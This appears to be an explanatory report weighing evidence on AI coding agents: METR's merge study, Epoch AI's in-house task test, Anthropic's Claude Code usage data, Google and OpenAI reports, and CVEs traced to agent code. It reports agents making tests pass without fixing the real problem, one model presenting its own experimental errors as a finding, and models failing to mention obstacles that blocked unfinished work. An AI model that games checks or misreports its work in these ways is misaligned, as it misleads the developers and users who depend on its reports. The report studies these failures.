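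Four maintainers of three well-known Python projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Because maintainers do not always agree with one another and sometimes reject good code, METR adjusted the agents' results using human-written pull requests as a baseline. Maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores, according to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*.

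Some of the rejected code was poorly written or broke other parts of the project. The Decoder reports that many rejections were for the more basic error of not fixing the underlying problem. This is worse than METR's impression in early 2025 that agents often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests.

The agents in METR's study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones would probably do better. They also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor whose code falls short normally gets comments and tries again. METR cautions that its result does not show a fundamental limit on what agents can do. But writing comments and reviewing the code again takes time, even if the second version is excellent, and that matters to a maintainer with a long queue of pull requests.

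Some SWE-bench tests reject good code, which lowers the score, and others accept bad code, which raises it. These errors don't cancel out for a developer. If the online shop's tests pass, the developer still has to check whether the agent fixed the rounding or only made the tests pass.

METR's follow-up to its 2025 productivity trial suggests that later AI tools save time, but some developers refuse to work without AI, which undermines the trial's design. The trial randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI, so it can measure AI's effect only on tasks that developers are willing to do either way. If a developer expects an agent to cut a day of updating old code to an hour but expects no help with a subtle bug, they may offer the researchers only the bug. The trial would then miss the time saved on the update. Developers who gain the most from AI also have the most reason not to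 take part at all, so the measured gain is probably too small.

But the refusals are not good evidence of a large gain, since most developers in the 2025 trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own employees' jobs, rather than using automatic tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first full round, published in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research project design. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace, and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

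Epoch AI graded the work by hand, using the standards it applies to its staff. A score is the share of the criteria that a model's work met, and 100% means Epoch would be content to hand the task over to the model. In November, Epoch published a second set of results with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task.

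| Model | Published | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 82% |

A score of 65% does not mean that a model saves 65% of the work, because models may be meeting the easier criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who trusted the report would have believed this false finding, even if the model had done the rest well.

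In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. In general, models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to judge what mattered. In the November research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests they may be unreliable at checking their own output.

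The models succeeded at some tasks. Two Claude models analysed a data center at a contractor's level, although this is evidently a lower standard than the one for employees. Before the October results, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

Removing the chart task affects how to read the headline result, "None met the standard on any task." If Epoch drops a task once models master it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The result therefore applies only to the work Epoch still needed people for, and doesn't mean that models can't do any of Epoch's work.

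Eleven tasks at one research group are also too few to represent software development, and only some required much code. Epoch's employees can ask colleagues questions or revise a draft, but the models could not. The test is most useful as a check on benchmark scores. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own tasks. Only days earlier, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported a record index score of 174 for Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*.

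A single overall score can also hide weaknesses in coding. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that the previous GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in November in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall in their test of 206 professional tasks, but they called it "bad at software engineering". A developer choosing an agent would do better to look at the coding results alone.

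### How people use Claude Code

Vendors have records of what ordinary customers do, which outside testers lack. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Models classified each session from its transcript so that researchers did not have to read customers' conversations.

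On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each of the user's messages led to around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. In typical sessions with users who knew the subject well, Claude took about 12 actions per message, compared with five in novice sessions.

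Anthropic counts a session as a "verified success" only if a model judges that the user achieved the goal and the transcript contains firm evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Sessions "hit trouble" if they contained clear signs of failure, such as errors or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
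| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

In the table, "expertise" means knowledge of the task rather than of programming. An accountant who can state exactly which rules a script must follow counts as an expert even without knowing the programming language. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Anthropic concludes that a background in coding matters less than understanding the problem.

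This is plausible, but the method could have produced part of the pattern. Claude rated the user's expertise from the same transcript that showed how the session went, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session full of misunderstandings could therefore make a knowledgeable person look like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type, value, month and subject, which accounts for other differences between users but doesn't correct this problem with the ratings.

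Many people close a session without running a test or thanking the agent, so the low rates of verified success do not mean that most sessions failed. The higher rates are also less reassuring than they look. Anthropic can't see whether anyone later used the code. Passing tests count as evidence of success, but METR had just shown that code often passes tests without being fit to merge. The classifiers agreed with a stronger model on "the majority of sessions", which is a modest standard, and no human made the final check.

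Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Anthropic's customers may have had fewer bugs to fix, but other uses also grew, with writing and data analysis rising from about 10% to 20% of sessions. If the number of repair sessions had stayed the same while total sessions grew by about 74%, their share would still have fallen from 33% to 19%.

The study overlaps with the weeks when, as Anthropic admitted in its post-mortem, three changes made Claude Code worse. Success rates still rose over the full period, for both software workers and others. A few bad weeks can easily go unnoticed in a seven-month trend, so the rise neither confirms nor refutes the complaints of that spring. The study also excludes sessions without a human participant, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use. These include the automated pipelines where a person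 is least likely to see a mistake.

### What Google and OpenAI reported

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026, using evidence from its own engineers, that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This fits Anthropic's finding that users mostly decide what to build and leave the details to the agent.

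The 88% may include changes where a person typed one sentence of guidance as well as changes where a person rewrote half the code, so it isn't a failure rate. The remaining 12% or so is perhaps more striking, because roughly one change in eight needed no such help at Google, which has demanding engineering standards. But Google can choose which changes to give an agent alone, and it probably starts with the simplest ones, so the figure doesn't show how well agents would handle the rest unaided.

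OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests of whether models report honestly on unfinished work, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked them, such as a missing file.

This can be worse for a user than an obvious failure. If the online shop's agent can't find the file of tax rates, the developer can supply it in a minute, but only if the agent's closing message mentions the problem. Otherwise the developer may not find out until customers complain. People who delegate long tasks rely heavily on that message because they haven't watched the steps.

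This result is more credible than a vendor's favorable claims about its own product, because OpenAI had no commercial reason to invent it. The tasks were simulated, however, so they don't measure how often the omission happens in customers' work. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the problem, but someone who uses the same model in another harness may not have them.

### Tracing security flaws to agents

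None of these tests of usefulness looked closely at security. An agent's code could pass its tests, satisfy the user and count as a verified success in Anthropic's study while containing a security flaw. Most working solutions in the SusVibes benchmark contained one. Such benchmarks show what agents do on selected tasks, but learning how much insecure code reaches the public requires tracing known vulnerabilities back to their source.

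Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar traces CVEs to code that AI tools wrote, and it had found 74 by spring 2026. These cases show that agents' mistakes reach published software, where they can affect people who have never used an agent.

The true number is probably much higher, because AI-written code is hard to recognise afterwards. Claude Code's co-author line is optional, code copied from a chat window doesn't have one, and few contributors disclose AI use even when projects ask them to. A flaw traced to an unmarked commit will usually have to be attributed to the person named as its author.

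The CVE catalogue is incomplete too. Flaws in a small shop's website rarely get an entry, and no outsider can trace a flaw in a company's private code. Other flaws have not been found yet, and those in code that agents wrote in late 2026 have had little time to appear in any such count.

A flaw can also be wrongly attributed to the agent. A line naming Claude shows that the agent took part in a commit, but a person may have written the faulty code or told the agent to leave out a safeguard.

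Even a perfect count would not show whether agents write less secure code than people, because researchers would also need to know how much code each group had written and trace human mistakes in the same way. The 74 CVEs are few compared with the millions of commits that carry Claude's name, but most commits never receive a serious security review. As agents write a larger share of software, the count will probably rise even if their code becomes safer.
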